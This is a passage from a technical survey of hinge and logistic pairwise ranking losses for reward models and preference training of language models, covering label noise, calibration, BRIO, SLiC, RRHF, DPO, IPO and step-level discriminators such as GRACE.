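On a single pair, the hinge loss is less sensitive to wrong labels than the logistic loss, but this doesn't improve the ranking, because the preferred response still scores higher under both. If raters always prefer one response but 10% of the labels are reversed by accident, the best logistic gap is 2.20. If 40% are reversed, it falls to 0.41. The best hinge gap stays at m until half the labels are wrong.

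With several responses, the hinge loss can do worse. Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.931. The best hinge scores are 2, 1 and 0. If 15% of the labels are reversed at random, the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.57 and 0.80, and the best hinge scores become 1, 0 and 0, so B and C tie. The logistic scores shrink from 2.60, 0.41 and 0 to 1.46, 0.24 and 0, but they stay in the same order. Random reversals can't change the logistic order here as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, because they move every response's win rate toward one half in the same proportion, and the logistic scores rank the responses by win rate.

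The hinge loss also does not protect a scorer from a rater's confident mistake. Suppose a scorer correctly puts one response 5 above another, but the rater prefers the lower-scored one. The labeled winner's score minus the loser's is then −5, where the hinge and logistic losses both have a slope of about −1, so the wrong label pulls on the scores almost equally hard under either loss. Both losses also grow without limit as this gap becomes more negative.

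The allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers does provide a ceiling. It changes the loss to

−log(0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ)).

This loss can never exceed 3.0, and at a gap of −5 its slope is only −0.11. A label that strongly contradicts the scorer therefore has little effect, but training also does little to correct a pair that the scorer has badly wrong. The linear loss makes the same trade-off relative to the squared loss, but less strongly.

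Much of the noise in preference data is milder. Sun and colleagues calculate how often labels agree with the true order if the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution and errors follow the logistic curve. In their examples, agreement ranges from about 67% to 84%, depending on how discerning the raters are and how much the responses vary. Most of those errors fall on close pairs, for which the Bradley–Terry model already predicts frequent errors. Their experiments covered error rates from 5% to 38% but didn't test a hinge loss.

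On this evidence, resistance to wrong labels is a poor reason to choose the hinge loss.

### When the order is enough

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the published version of their 2024 paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) question whether a reward model needs to predict accurate probabilities. If a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any model that ranks them correctly will select the same response, so doubling or cubing every score makes no difference. They compare this with ordinary classifiers, which are often overconfident but still useful because their decisions are accurate. Predicting calibrated probabilities may be harder than ranking responses correctly, so it is only worth doing if the probabilities are needed.

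This argument justifies the hinge loss in discarding the strength of a preference, but not in producing false ties, because a tie gets the order wrong. Still, a false tie does limited harm when the scores are used to select the best response. In the first three-response example, the hinge scores still rank A first, so the tie between B and C doesn't change which response is selected.

Sun and colleagues tested their scorers by choosing the best of 500 responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning uses scores differently, because it trains a model to increase its average reward, which depends on the sizes of the scores.

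Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength β. As Tang and colleagues show, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt still makes no difference, but the gaps do. Take the case where A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.55 and A beats C with probability 0.917. If the original model gives the three responses equal probability and β = 1, the results are:

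| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic scores | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Probability after training | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Hinge scores (m = 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability after training | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Both scorers put A, B and C in the right order, but the hinge scores make B almost three times as likely as C, although raters can barely tell them apart. Changing β doesn't fix this because it rescales the equal gaps together, so A's advantage over B still matches B's advantage over C. Changing the margin m also rescales the gaps together, and doubling it has the same effect as halving β.

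The sizes of rewards matter even more when rewards add up over time, as in the robot and Atari tasks. Rewards of 2 and 2 over two steps total 4, while rewards of 3 and 0 total 3. Squaring every reward keeps the order of the individual rewards but reverses the order of the totals, which become 8 and 9. Christiano and colleagues trained on the summed rewards of whole clips, so the loss partly constrained how step rewards combine.

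By 2022, researchers at Anthropic were relying directly on the probabilities their preference models predicted. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that preference models trained on judgments of helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. With a calibrated model, if training raises the typical score by 1, people should prefer the new responses to the old ones about 73% of the time. A model trained with a hinge loss doesn't provide such a prediction, although one could afterwards fit a curve that converts its score gaps to probabilities.

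The prediction holds only for responses like those that raters had compared. To test this, the researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a language model to get high scores from one preference model and scored its responses with both. The two scores agreed closely at first, but later the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The logistic loss had calibrated the scores on the original data, and reinforcement learning then moved the responses away from that data.

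Even where the scores are calibrated, log-odds may not be the right quantity to maximize. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their paper that there is "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, except that it was simple and earlier work had done so. They suspected that penalizing bad responses more heavily might improve the model's worst behavior. This change would keep the responses in the same order, so it wouldn't affect a system that picks the best of 500, but it could change what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

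## 2022 to 2024: hinge losses on a language model's own likelihoods

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from a reward model, keeps four models in memory: the language model in training, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the reward from an unfinished response. But a language model already assigns a log-probability to every output. With this log-probability as the score, a pairwise loss can train the language model directly, by raising the probability of the better output relative to the worse one.

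The large margin language model of 2018 also used its own likelihood as the score, but only to choose from a list of candidates, and the training made it a poor model of text. From 2022, researchers applied hinge losses to models that still had to generate text after training.

### BRIO

Summarization models usually learn from one reference summary per article, which doesn't teach them how to rank two imperfect summaries. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this problem in BART, a widely used summarizer. For each news article, it compared the BART candidate summaries with the highest and lowest scores on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability only 54.8% of the time.

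Their method continues the training of such a model:

1. The model generates 16 varied candidate summaries of an article.
2. A program ranks them by ROUGE.
3. The score of each candidate is its log-probability divided by L^α, where L is its length in tokens and α is a constant.
4. Each of the 120 pairs contributes a hinge loss, whose margin is a base value times the difference in rank.
5. The total, multiplied by a weight γ, joins the ordinary likelihood loss on the reference summary.

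The best candidate must therefore lead the second by one unit of margin and the last by fifteen. The 2021 translation reranker set its margins from differences in BLEU. BRIO's margins depend only on rank, so adjacent candidates need the same gap whether their ROUGE scores differ by 0.1 or by 10.

On the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, ROUGE-1 (the version that counts single words) rose from 44.3 with BART to 47.8 with BRIO, which now ordered 79.6% of the best–worst pairs correctly. When beam search kept 100 candidates instead of 4, BRIO's ROUGE-1 rose further to 48.2, while BART's fell to 42.8 because the search found more bad summaries to which BART gave high probabilities.

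BRIO's training ranked candidates by ROUGE, the same metric used to test it, but that doesn't explain the whole gain. With candidates ranked by BERTScore instead, ROUGE-1 still reached 47.5. The ranking also removed the phrase "click here", which BART had learned from some of the reference summaries. BART wrote it in 96 test summaries and BRIO in none, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely ranked high.

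How the candidates are ranked determines what the model learns. *BRIDO* (2025) keeps BRIO's loss but ranks each candidate by its similarity to the other candidates, to reduce hallucination. The idea is presumably that the same invented detail rarely appears in several candidates.

### SLiC and RRHF

*Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues at Google, 2022) introduced a similar method called SLiC, for sequence likelihood calibration. "Calibration" here means that better outputs get higher likelihoods, not that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. SLiC uses each candidate's log-probability as its score, without dividing by length. It ranks candidates by how closely the model's internal representation of each one matches that of the reference, so training does not use ROUGE.

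They compared four losses on four summarization datasets, tuning the learning rate and any margin for each:

| Loss on the candidates | Average gain in ROUGE over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Hinge, fixed margin | 4.27% |
| Hinge, margin grows with the difference in similarity | 3.63% |
| Hinge, margin grows with the difference in rank, as in BRIO | 3.49% |
| Expected similarity, no margin | 3.47% |

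Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the exact similarities. The evidence is modest, because the fixed margin had the highest ROUGE-1 on three of the datasets but the lowest on the fourth, and the gaps between the losses are small compared with the gain that all four losses share. Still, the result doesn't support the more elaborate margins, and a fixed margin is simpler. Zhao and colleagues set it to 10 for their final models.

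*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an early alternative to PPO for chatbots, simplified the loss further by dropping the margin, because the results were good without it and tuning it takes time. For each prompt, RRHF collects several responses from the model itself, other models or people, and a reward model ranks them. Each response's score is its average log-probability per token, and each pair adds max(0, −Δ) to the loss, so a pair stops contributing as soon as it is in the right order.

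With a zero margin, the ranking loss is zero even when all responses have the same score. RRHF mostly avoids this problem by adding a likelihood loss on the best response, which keeps raising that response's probability and opens a gap even when the ranking loss is zero.

In the main test, Yuan and colleagues used RRHF to train Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward of its responses rose from −1.18 to −1.03, the same as with PPO. In a test with slightly different samples, training on the best response alone, without the ranking loss, reached −1.14, so most of the improvement came from the ranking loss. Human raters preferred RRHF's responses to PPO's in 27 cases, preferred PPO's in 25, and called 48 ties.

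RRHF's stability depended on sampling the responses before training. When the model instead trained on fresh samples of its own, the average reward jumped to 0.34, but the responses became friendly and empty, mostly thanks and offers of further help. A penalty for moving away from the original model fixed this but required keeping that model in memory. The hinge loss could not prevent the problem because it only compares the responses it is given, and the reward model had ranked them badly.

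### The likelihood term

All these methods add a likelihood loss on good text, because a hinge loss alone can lower the probability of both outputs, as happened with the 2018 model. Suppose the preferred output has a log-probability of −20, the other has −18, and the margin is 1. Training can reach zero loss by raising the preferred output to −17, or by lowering it to −30 and the other to −31.

Adding a likelihood loss on the preferred output, with weight λ, makes the second solution's total loss 13λ higher than the first's. RRHF applies this loss to the best response in each set. BRIO and SLiC apply it to the reference summary, which is usually not one of the candidates, so it helps keep the candidates' likelihoods from falling only indirectly, through the shared network.

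It is less clear how much the term matters. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained on BRIO's ranking loss alone can no longer generate summaries, although it still ranks them well. Raising γ from its best value of 100 to 1,000 lowered ROUGE-1 from 47.8 to 46.8, still well above BART's. In SLiC, by contrast, about 85% of the gain remained without any such term. SLiC's alternative, a penalty for moving away from the starting model's predictions on the reference text, worked as well as the likelihood loss. The two methods differ in their scores, candidates and training schedules, and the experiments don't show which difference made SLiC more robust.

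### Margins in log-probability, and length

A ranking SVM can rescale its scores to suit any margin, but a language model can't do the same with its log-probabilities, because doubling them all would square every probability and the squares would no longer add up to 1. A margin on the plain log-probability therefore sets a fixed ratio between the probabilities of the two outputs. With SLiC's margin of 10, the loss reaches zero only when the preferred output is at least about 22,000 times as probable as the other.

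But shorter outputs tend to have higher log-probabilities, so a gap in log-probability between two outputs also reflects any difference in length. For example, summary A might have 40 tokens and summary B 20, both with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token. The table gives the hinge loss on this pair under each method's score and margin (for BRIO, the margin between neighbors in the ranking).

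| Score and margin | A's score | B's score | Loss if A is preferred | Loss if B is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, m = 10 (SLiC) | −20 | −10 | 20 | 0 |
| Divided by L^0.6, m = 0.1 (BRIO on XSum) | −2.19 | −1.66 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Divided by L, m = 0 (RRHF) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided by L², m = 0.001 (BRIO on CNN/DailyMail) | −0.0125 | −0.025 | 0 | 0.0135 |

With the plain log-probability as the score, the pair trains the model only if the longer summary is the better one, whereas dividing by L², where L is the summary's length, means it does so only if the shorter one is better. With a zero margin, the score's units don't matter, but how the score treats length still determines which output scores higher.

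Margins for different scores are hard to compare. BRIO uses a margin of 0.1 on XSum, a set of BBC articles, and 0.001 on CNN/DailyMail, but the smaller margin requires a larger gap in plain log-probability. For two summaries of average length, counting each word as a token, the required gap is 0.66 on XSum (23 words) and 3.1 on CNN/DailyMail (56 words).

A sensible rule is to train the same score that will later select the output. BRIO takes α from the beam search of the original model. SLiC's models do nearly as well with plain log-probability in the search as with a length correction, whereas their starting models scored about 5% lower without the correction. (SimPO, a later method, puts a margin on the average log-probability inside a logistic loss.)

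### SLiC-HF

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity to a reference with human preferences. Their loss is

max(0, m − log p(preferred) + log p(other)) − λ log p(reference),

with m = 1. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using 117,000 posts with reference summaries and 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI researchers had collected for an earlier study. Most experiments used a 770-million-parameter version of T5, Google's open language model, which they first fine-tuned on the reference summaries.

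The direct variant trains on the human comparisons as they are. The other variant, sample-and-rank, generates eight summaries of each post with the fine-tuned model and uses a second model to rank them. A ranker with 11 billion parameters, which compares two summaries and picks one, matched the human choice on 73.2% of held-out pairs, against 71.3% for a reward model of the same size that scores one summary at a time. A knockout tournament among the eight summaries takes seven comparisons, each of which yields a training pair.

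The table shows how often the ranker preferred a model's summary to the reference.

| Training | Average words | Win rate against references |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on references only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Then fine-tuned on summaries people preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| Then fine-tuned on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, samples judged by the reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
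| SLiC-HF, samples judged by the ranker | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The most informative comparison is between the third row and the last. For both models, the ranker compared eight samples per post, but the model in the third row trained only on the winners. Training on the losers as well raised the win rate by 21 points. Some of that gain may be due to length, since the summaries also grew by a third, and the ranker that chose the training pairs also judged the results.

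Human raters also preferred SLiC-HF. On 100 posts, they chose its summary as the best of four 73% of the time, the reference summary 13% of the time, and the summaries from the two fine-tuned models 5% of the time each. SLiC-HF kept its lead over the fine-tuned models among summaries of similar length.

The comparison with PPO used summaries from the 6-billion-parameter model in the earlier OpenAI study. Raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to PPO's by 66% to 34%, although SLiC-HF's model was about an eighth of the size. But SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, averaging 36.9 words to PPO's 33.0, and among summaries of similar length the two methods did about equally well. When SLiC-HF used the reward model instead of the ranker, its lead was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. The two systems started from models of about equal quality, but they differed in architecture and in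 the model that supplied the judgments. The result shows that a hinge loss can match PPO on this task, but not that the loss itself is better. SLiC-HF also needed about a quarter of PPO's memory for model weights and could generate all its samples in parallel before training began.

The direct variant's loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. Zhao and colleagues suspect the human comparisons caused this, because other models wrote the summaries being compared, and those may be unlike anything the model in training would write. The score may also have contributed. As the table of scores shows, a hinge loss on plain log-probability acts most strongly on pairs in which the longer text won. One way to reduce that loss is to make the model less likely to stop early, which lengthens everything it writes. But sample-and-rank uses the same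 score and its summaries did reach a stable length, so the score can't be the whole explanation.

The direct variant's 82.9% also depended on the ranker, which Zhao and colleagues used to select the best checkpoint, where the summaries had not yet grown too long. Developers without a ranker would need another way to decide when to stop training.

### DPO, IPO and the hinge loss as one family

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, also trains on the model's own probabilities, but it compares them with those of a frozen reference model, usually the model's own starting point. The derivation begins with the ideal result of reinforcement learning described in the previous section, in which each response's probability is

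p = p_ref × exp(score/β) / Z,

where p_ref is its original probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

score = β log(p/p_ref) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the score gap, leaving

Δ = βρ, where ρ = log(p/p_ref) for the preferred response − log(p/p_ref) for the other.

In words, ρ is how far training has widened the log-probability gap since the start. Any loss on a reward model's score gap can now train the language model. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues use this to put three methods into one family:

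- DPO is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−βρ)).
- IPO, from Azar and colleagues, is the squared loss, (βρ − 1)².
- The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βρ), is their version of SLiC.

They prove that, at the optimum, training the language model this way gives the same result as fitting a reward model with the same loss and then doing ideal reinforcement learning with that reward model.

This "SLiC", the hinge loss on ρ, differs from the original, which has no reference model. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred summary a log-probability of −20 and the other −10, so the gap between them is −10. SLiC-HF, with m = 1, trains until the gap is +1, a change of 11. The hinge loss on ρ, with β = 1, stops once the gap has risen by 1, when the preferred summary is still 9 behind. If the gap instead starts at +10, SLiC-HF has zero loss on the pair, while the version with a reference model still widens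 the gap by 1.

Measuring likelihoods relative to a reference model removes the advantage that short outputs have, but it no longer guarantees that the preferred output ends up more probable than the rejected one. This is a drawback for beam search, which looks for the most probable output. It matters less for sampling, where any particular long text is naturally less probable than a particular short one.

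### Why a flat loss limits drift

With a reference model, the point where the loss goes flat also limits how far training moves the model. The hinge loss on a pair goes flat at ρ = 1/β, and the squared loss pushes ρ back down if it rises above that value. The logistic loss never goes flat, so it doesn't set a limit in this way.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the IPO paper. There are three responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and in the data the first always beats the second and third, and the second always beats the third. With small gradient steps on the probabilities themselves, one can work out where the first response's probability ends up:

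| Loss | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| Hinge | 67% | 99.995% |
| Squared (IPO) | 56% | 99.9% |

DPO's β is meant to keep the model close to the reference, but here no value of β prevents the first response from getting all the probability. Tang and colleagues point out that real preferences are almost never so one-sided. But the data can still look one-sided when each pair has only one label. The right-hand column shows that with the hinge loss at β = 0.1, training stops at a finite gap, but by then the model almost always gives the same answer.

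Near the starting point, the smooth losses behave alike. For small ρ, the average loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)β × average of ρ + ½f″(0)β² × average of ρ²,

where f is the loss as a function of βρ. The second term rewards wider gaps because f′(0) is negative, and the third penalizes any movement from the reference model. The ratio of f″(0) to |f′(0)| sets the strength of the penalty. It is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same initial restraint. The hinge loss is straight at zero and has no such penalty. All its restraint comes from the corner.

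This restraint applies only to the responses in the dataset. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning, the KL divergence, measures how far the new model has moved on responses it generates itself. In a summarization experiment, Tang and colleagues found that movement on the dataset's responses and movement on the model's own responses rose together when β was large. When β was small, the model moved far from its starting point and the two no longer reliably rose together.

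### Do the losses perform differently?

Tang and colleagues compared six losses on summarization, including these three. They varied β and evaluated each model every 2,000 steps, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the model drifted from its starting point. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar amounts of drift. The best β was about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated version (the squared hinge) and about 10 for most of the others. In a second test, another language model compared 2,000 summaries from each model with those of a fixed opponent. The losses again performed about equally, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

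This is good evidence that the shape of the loss makes little difference with a reference model and a tuned β. It doesn't cover the original SLiC or SLiC-HF, which add a likelihood term instead of using a reference model.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, tested a related idea without a reference model. Their basic loss raises the likelihood of the preferred response and, at each position in the other response, pushes that response's token below a likely alternative. The pairwise version multiplies this loss by

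σ((m − Δ)/τ),

where Δ is the gap in log-probability and τ controls how gradually the multiplier falls from 1 to 0. A pair therefore counts for less as its gap passes m. They also tried a hard switch that drops straight to zero at m, as the slope of a hinge loss does.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human comparisons. A language model judge compared the trained model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the win rates are averages over three runs. For the second round, the researchers added new responses that a reward model had ranked.

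| Method | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Hard switch | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Gradual switch | 52.0% | 54.7% |

(PPO reached 48.5%.)

Ignoring settled pairs helped by about 2 points, and making the switch gradual added 4 or 5 more. The second gain might come from removing the hinge loss's sharp corner, or from the slope of the gradual multiplier. Following that slope directly widens the gap, whereas a hard switch has no slope to follow. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate the two explanations.

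In *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking*, Liu and Henao (2025) made a more recent comparison with DPO on a much smaller task, replacing a single word to improve a sentence. They trained BERT, a model that predicts missing words, to rank five possible substitutes in the order given by BARTScore, an automatic measure of text quality. They used BRIO's margin ranking loss, in which margins grow with the difference in rank, but applied it to BERT's raw scores for the five words. Alignment is the similarity between the model's scores and BARTScore's, and quality is a ratio that compares the sentence's BARTScore with and without the substitute. Higher is better for both, and the figures are averages over four datasets.

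| Loss | Alignment | Quality of substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Margin ranking | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| DPO, extended to a full ranking | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| DPO, comparing neighbors in the ranking | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Margin ranking plus a quality term | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The margin loss ordered the candidates better than either form of DPO but led to worse substitutes. Liu and Henao attribute the worse substitutes to the loss using only the order of the scores, so a model can do well by ranking five poor words correctly. DPO also learns only from the order, but its reference model may have kept it closer to BERT's original, better suggestions. The margin loss had neither a reference model nor a likelihood term. When Liu and Henao added a term to it that rewards a high average BARTScore, quality rose to DPO's level and alignment improved too. They didn't give DPO the same term, so the last row doesn't show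 that the margin loss is the better starting point.

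## 2023 to 2026: discriminators that judge reasoning steps and generated text

Developers can also use a separate discriminator to steer what a language model writes, without changing the model's probabilities. The speech and translation rerankers chose among finished sentences, but a discriminator that scores unfinished text can catch a mistake before it makes the rest of the output worse.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, did this to make a language model's continuations of novels and hotel reviews less generic and repetitive. They trained four discriminators, which judged repetition, relevance to the preceding text, word choice, and whether a new sentence contradicted or merely restated an earlier one. During beam search, each partial continuation got the score

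log p + λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + λ₃s₃ + λ₄s₄,

where p is the language model's probability, each s is a discriminator's score and each λ is a learned weight.

Three of the four discriminators learned from pairs in which the better text was the real continuation and the worse one came from the language model or, for relevance, from a different passage. Their objective, which Holtzman and colleagues call the "ranking log likelihood", is log σ(Δ), the logistic pairwise loss rather than the hinge. The fourth discriminator was an ordinary classifier. Raters preferred the guided text to the same language model's unguided text by 47% to 32% for novels and 47% to 34% for reviews, and called the rest ties.

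### GRACE

When a language model works through a math problem step by step, it may give a wrong next step a higher probability than the right one. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, trained a discriminator with the hinge loss to correct this. Their method needs a reference solution to each training problem, but nobody has to label individual steps:

1. The language model writes several solutions to each problem. Those with a wrong final answer must contain at least one wrong step, so only these are useful. Each task used roughly 100,000 of them.
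2. The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, borrowed from bioinformatics, matches the steps of each wrong solution to the steps of the reference. It compares their meanings and allows for missing or extra steps.
3. A program goes through the matched steps until it finds one whose numerical result differs from the reference. The reference step and the wrong step become a training pair, and the correct steps before them become the shared context.
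4. The discriminator trains on these pairs with the loss max(0, m − Δ), where m = 1.

Suppose the reference solution and the sampled solution both start with 3 × 4 = 12, but the reference continues with 12 − 5 = 7 and the sample with 12 + 5 = 17. Training teaches the discriminator that, after the shared first step, "12 − 5 = 7" should score at least 1 higher than "12 + 5 = 17".

Khalifa and colleagues also tried creating incorrect reasoning steps by editing correct ones, but this didn't help because the edits were too easy to spot and didn't resemble the model's own mistakes. The 2021 translation reranker had a similar problem with human translations in its training pairs.

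To solve a new problem, the language model proposes up to 20 candidates for the next step. The program keeps the candidate with the highest value of

(1 − β) log p + βs,

where p is the language model's probability for the step, s is the discriminator's score and β is a number between 0 and 1. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty strength in DPO.) The process repeats until the solution reaches a final answer.

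### Adding a score to a log-probability

The sum comes from taking the logarithm of a product in Bayes' rule. The probability of a step, given that it is correct, is proportional to the probability of the step times the probability that such a step is correct. Khalifa and colleagues use exp(s) in place of the probability of correctness, but the hinge loss does not make exp(s) proportional to a probability. The weight β therefore has to convert between the scale of s and that of log-probabilities.

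This makes the scale of the scores matter, whereas scale has no effect when a reranker uses only the scorer's own ranking. For example, if a correct step has a log-probability of −6 and a wrong one has −3, the language model assigns the wrong step about 20 times the probability.

| Discriminator scores (correct, wrong) | β | Total for correct step | Total for wrong step | Chosen step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
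| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.7 | −1.45 | −1.25 | wrong |
| 1, −1 | 0.7 | −1.10 | −1.60 | correct |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.80 | −1.00 | correct |

The discriminator ranks the two steps correctly in every row. In the first row, the gap between their scores equals the margin, so the hinge loss is zero, but the gap is too small to outweigh the language model's score. Doubling the discriminator's scores or raising β fixes this. A larger margin would therefore change the decisions unless someone retuned β to compensate.

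GRACE also limits the scores to between −1 and 1, so no two scores can differ by more than 2. With β = 0.7, the value for this model on GSM8K (a set of grade-school math problems), the discriminator's scores can rank a correct step above a wrong one only if the language model gives the wrong step less than about 106 times the probability of the correct one. When Khalifa and colleagues raised β from 0, accuracy rose at first, then fell because the language model's own probabilities also help identify the correct step.

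They also found that the loss on held-out pairs was a better guide to when to stop training than the share of those pairs ranked correctly. That makes sense if the size of the score gap matters, since a gap of 0.01 counts as a correct ordering but would hardly affect which step is chosen.

### Pairs helped more than the margin

The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each of two small models solved. FLAN-T5-Large had 778 million parameters and was trained on the task, while LLaMA-7B was given only six examples in its prompt. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. Majority voting samples 40 solutions (20 for LLaMA) and picks the most common answer.

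| Method | FLAN-T5-Large | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.9 | 12.9 |
| Most likely of the sampled steps (β = 0) | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Majority voting | 33.3 | 20.7 |
| GRACE | 34.3 | 16.2 |
| GRACE with majority voting | 36.3 | 30.9 |

With FLAN-T5-Large, GRACE beat greedy decoding by 7.4 points, but it beat majority voting, which needs no discriminator, by only 1 point. With LLaMA-7B it did worse than voting, though combining the two worked much better than either alone. Among 200 problems that both GRACE and greedy decoding answered correctly, annotators found a major mistake in the reasoning of 5% of GRACE's solutions and 9% of the greedy ones.

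Khalifa and colleagues then trained the discriminator with three different losses and measured accuracy on about 1,000 development problems, averaged over three runs:

| Loss | Accuracy with FLAN-T5-Large |
|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 16.8% |
| Logistic pairwise | 37.6% |
| Hinge (max-margin) | 38.2% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of the hinge and logistic losses on a language-model task, and the result is close to a tie. The difference of 0.6 points is about six problems, and Khalifa and colleagues call the two losses comparable. They don't report retuning β for each loss. The logistic loss probably produces wider gaps, so its best β may well be lower.

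Both pairwise losses beat binary cross-entropy by over 20 points. Scale could again explain part of the gap, since the classifier's score was a probability between 0 and 1 and so had half the range. But a score with too little influence would leave accuracy near that of the language model alone, which was 27.5% on the test set. The classifier must have favored wrong steps, possibly because a classifier can lower its loss by recognizing hard problems, which doesn't help it choose between two candidates for the same step. The result may not carry over to other tasks, since classifiers usually did better than pairwise scorers in Sun and colleagues' dialogue experiments.

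A more recent comparison also favors a pairwise loss for math. *HSRM* (2026) trains a small verifier on a language model's internal states and uses it to pick the best of several solutions. The verifier picked better solutions when trained with the logistic pairwise loss than with binary cross-entropy or ListMLE, a loss that fits a complete ranking. With the pairwise loss, it reached 85.93% on GSM8K with eight solutions per problem. The paper attributes this to the verifier only having to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. Fitting a complete ranking also requires ordering the correct solutions among themselves, and the labels give no basis for that order. The comparison didn't include a hinge loss.

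### Ranking the steps within a solution

GRACE compares two possible next steps, while *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) compares the steps of a single solution with one another. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers usually train it with binary cross-entropy to label each step correct or incorrect. Li and Li instead define a step's score as the log-odds that a solution continued from that step will end in the right answer.

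Under a mild assumption, these scores provably follow a predictable order. The score rises with each correct step because fewer chances to go wrong remain. After a mistake, it keeps falling because each further wrong step makes recovery less likely. The assumption is that an ideal solver usually follows a correct step with another and succeeds more often from a correct step than from a wrong one. This assumption also implies a large drop in score between the correct steps and the wrong ones.

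Their loss builds in this drop with a margin, but it isn't a hinge loss. For each correct step c, it is

−log [ exp(s(c)) / (A + B) ],

where A is the sum of exp(s) over c and everything correct before it, and B is the sum of exp(s + m) over the wrong steps. The starting point counts as a correct step with a score fixed at 0. If there is just one wrong step, comparing it with the starting point gives log(1 + exp(m − Δ)), a logistic loss with a margin inside. Unlike the hinge loss, it still widens the gap after Δ reaches m.

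Training only ranks steps within a solution, but Li and Li choose among solutions to a problem by comparing the lowest step score in each. The fixed starting score also helps with this comparison because it gives the solutions a common zero.

In one example, a model makes a sign error in the fourth step of solving x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The classifier's estimated probability of correctness falls from 0.85 to 0.63 at that step. The ranking model's score falls from −0.07 to −5.4, which lowers its predicted chance of success from 48% to 0.4%.

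The main test used MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems. When choosing among 128 solutions per problem from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the ranking model reached 51.4% accuracy and the classifier 39.8%. This comparison favors the ranking model most, because the classifier's accuracy fell as the number of solutions grew. With eight solutions, the figures were 47.6% and 43.6%.

Li and Li also varied the margin. This table shows accuracy on MATH500 with 128 solutions from each of three language models. The classifier's results come from the main experiment, which used slightly more training data.

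| Margin m | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| 8 | 44.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |

Without a margin, the ranking loss did clearly worse than the classifier on solutions from two of the three models. So comparing steps was not enough by itself here, whereas in GRACE it accounted for nearly all of the gain.

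The size of the margin matters a great deal here, whereas in a ranking SVM it was only a convention. Because exp(s + m) equals exp(m) × exp(s), adding m to a wrong step's score has the same effect as counting that step exp(m) times. That is about 7 times for a margin of 2, 55 times for 4, and 9 million times for 16. The order of the correct steps gets no such extra weight. The margin therefore sets how much weight the loss gives to separating correct steps from wrong ones, relative to ordering the correct steps, and rescaling the scores can't undo it. Li and Li give a similar explanation for the poor results at both ends of the range of margins.

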